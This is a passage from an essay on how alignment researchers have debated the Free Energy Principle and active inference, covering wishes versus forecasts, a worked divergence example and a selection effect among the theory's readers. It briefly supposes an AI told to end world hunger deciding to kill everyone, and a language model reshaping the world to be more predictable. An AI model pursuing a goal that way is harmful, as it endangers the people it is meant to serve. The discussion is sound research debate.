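This is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misreading. In a footnote to their simplified account, Friston and colleagues credit Millidge with what may be a better analogy for the principle than the one in their text. That analogy is Noether's theorem, which Byrnes also uses. Even Leventov, defending the principle in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, called active inference "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, though he meant that it is doomed in the same sense as Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful.

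Beck agreed that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning, and said this was because its proponents want to know what an agent is and aren't really trying to design better ones. He objected that reinforcement learning explains behaviour by beliefs and rewards together, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. She may think rain has a 50% chance and consider getting wet 4 times as bad as carrying the umbrella, or she may think rain has a 10% chance and consider getting wet 20 times as bad. Either way, the risk of getting wet is twice as bad as carrying the umbrella, so she takes it. If she had left it at home, nobody could tell whether the explanation was wrong about her beliefs or about how much she minds getting wet.

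The free-energy alternative describes a person by how often she does each thing in each circumstance, which avoids guessing wrongly about her motives. But different explanations of her behavior still fit the record, so anyone who wants to know what she believes needs further assumptions.

Beck thought this kind of definition could also make AI safer. An AI told to end world hunger might decide to kill everyone. Beck would instead record what human decision-makers do and what results, and train an AI to reproduce both. A second AI would then aim for somewhat better outcomes while keeping the same distribution of actions, which would rule out drastic actions. Jargon was no longer an obstacle by this point, and the two argued about the proposal on its merits. Byrnes liked the aim but doubted that the proposal would work, because many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about,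 are invisible, and an AI that invents something new will produce outcomes that aren't in any record.

Another commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* thought that formalization mostly wouldn't help with AI safety because there was less time left than people used to think. This argument would also count against much of agent foundations.

### Wanting and expecting

Lundh, Byrnes and Janus all had trouble with the step where active inference turns a preference into an optimistic belief. In the textbook's terms, a creature believes it will encounter the outcomes it prefers. Lundh couldn't see how this applied to bacteria, since beliefs about what is likely seem to require more than a single cell has. The technical sense of "belief" partly resolves his difficulty, because an observer can assign a probability distribution to a bacterium even if the bacterium itself represents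 nothing. But a belief that exists only in the observer's description can't make the bacterium swim towards food.

Byrnes thinks the objection he added to his post in December 2024, that what people want and what they expect can differ, contradicts the foundation of active inference. He explains in comments that the distinction matters to him because a mind that mixes its wishes with its forecasts should be prone to wishful thinking, yet people don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a wad of cash. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this because sensory prediction errors correct its model of the world, while a separate system learns to estimate reward. Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* was one of the first things he read in this area, and he says much of his later progress consisted of unlearning it.

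Whether he is right depends on how many distributions the agent has. Suppose someone badly wants a job but doubts she will get it. Her preference P gives the offer 95%, while her forecast Q gives it 5% if she applies and 0% if she doesn't. The divergence KL[Q‖P] is 2.65 if she applies and 3.00 if she doesn't, so she applies without expecting to succeed. If a single distribution were both her forecast and her goal, it would have to give the offer 5% and 95% at once.

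Byrnes's objection succeeds against the claim that a preference is literally a belief about what will happen. It fails against versions that keep P and Q separate, as Champion and colleagues do in their revised paper. But P and Q then look much like a desire and a belief. Byrnes could reply that everyone already had those two concepts, but he would then be disputing the theory's relevance rather than its truth.

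Janus hadn't known about active inference when writing "Simulators" and later merged the two frameworks. In a comment on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, Janus agreed with the translation between the frameworks and asked where the optimism in active inference comes from. Without that optimism, a language model that learned to act on the world would presumably try to make the world more predictable, which could produce outcomes very different from what animals and humans want. Kulveit guessed that in animals the optimism comes from fixed priors that evolution set on internal signals such as glucose.

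Janus also saw a possible approach to alignment. Developers could give a model the belief that everything will turn out fine by human values, then let it act to make that belief true. Janus admitted that this would still require solving the full alignment problem, but hoped that its peculiar form might suggest new ways to break the problem down. In 2025 another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, chose active inference and expected utility maximization as the two theories from which to build an account of agency.

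Other borrowings are harder to credit to Friston. Leventov and plex's list includes a 2022 post by Andrew Critch that defines boundaries as directed Markov blankets, and a 2023 post by Abram Demski arguing that agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets. Critch and Demski both work on agent foundations, and neither needed the free-energy literature to find the concept, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s.

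### Who gets that far

People who persist with a difficult theory differ from people who give up. Suppose 20 enthusiasts and 80 sceptics, all prepared readers, start on the papers, and half of the enthusiasts finish but only one in twenty of the sceptics does. Then 10 enthusiasts and 4 sceptics finish. Even if nobody changes their mind, 71% of those who finish will be in favour, compared with 20% of those who started.

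This makes praise from people who finished studying the theory weaker evidence than it looks, and their disappointment stronger evidence. Millidge had every reason to hope the theory would turn out well, and he understood it better than almost any critic. Sennesh was glad to be in a doctoral programme where he could use what he had learned, so he had something to lose if he found the theory empty. One reader, baffled by what Scott Alexander had written, spent much of his spare time on the principle and wrote a tutorial with Python code, whereas a less persistent reader would have left no written record.

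It's also debatable who counts as having understood. Byrnes describes the principle as its proponents do, but he wrote that Sennesh and Millidge had patiently tried, "perhaps failing", to explain it to him. While talking to Beck, he could list the parts of a reinforcement learning program, but for active inference he could only offer "something about generative models and probability distributions". In the pymdp library, an active inference agent stores how states produce observations, how actions change states, which observations it prefers, and what it believes at the start. Byrnes's point about wanting and expecting doesn't depend on knowing this, but his judgement that active inference is no help in thinking about algorithms might.

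New aids could change which readers get through the literature. Sanjeev Namjoshi has written a textbook for engineers, and the Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) advertises a weekly reading group for it. AI has also made it much faster to turn a paper into a working program. In *I Made a Paper I Don't Understand Run in the Browser*, Shimomoto describes seeing the term "active inference" in a daily research report. The same day, he used Claude Code to rewrite the original paper's program in simpler Python and add an interactive display. This took about two hours, whereas jamii had spent days on the literature in 2017 without getting a bandit to work.

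Shimomoto admits in his title that he had a running program and still didn't understand the paper. A display like his could help users understand it if they guessed what the agent would do before changing a setting, and then checked. Michael Polzin instead built software from the mathematics in the 2022 textbook, also with a lot of help from Claude Code, and published it with a request that people tell him where the reasoning is wrong. They would still need to know the theory well enough to spot a mistake.
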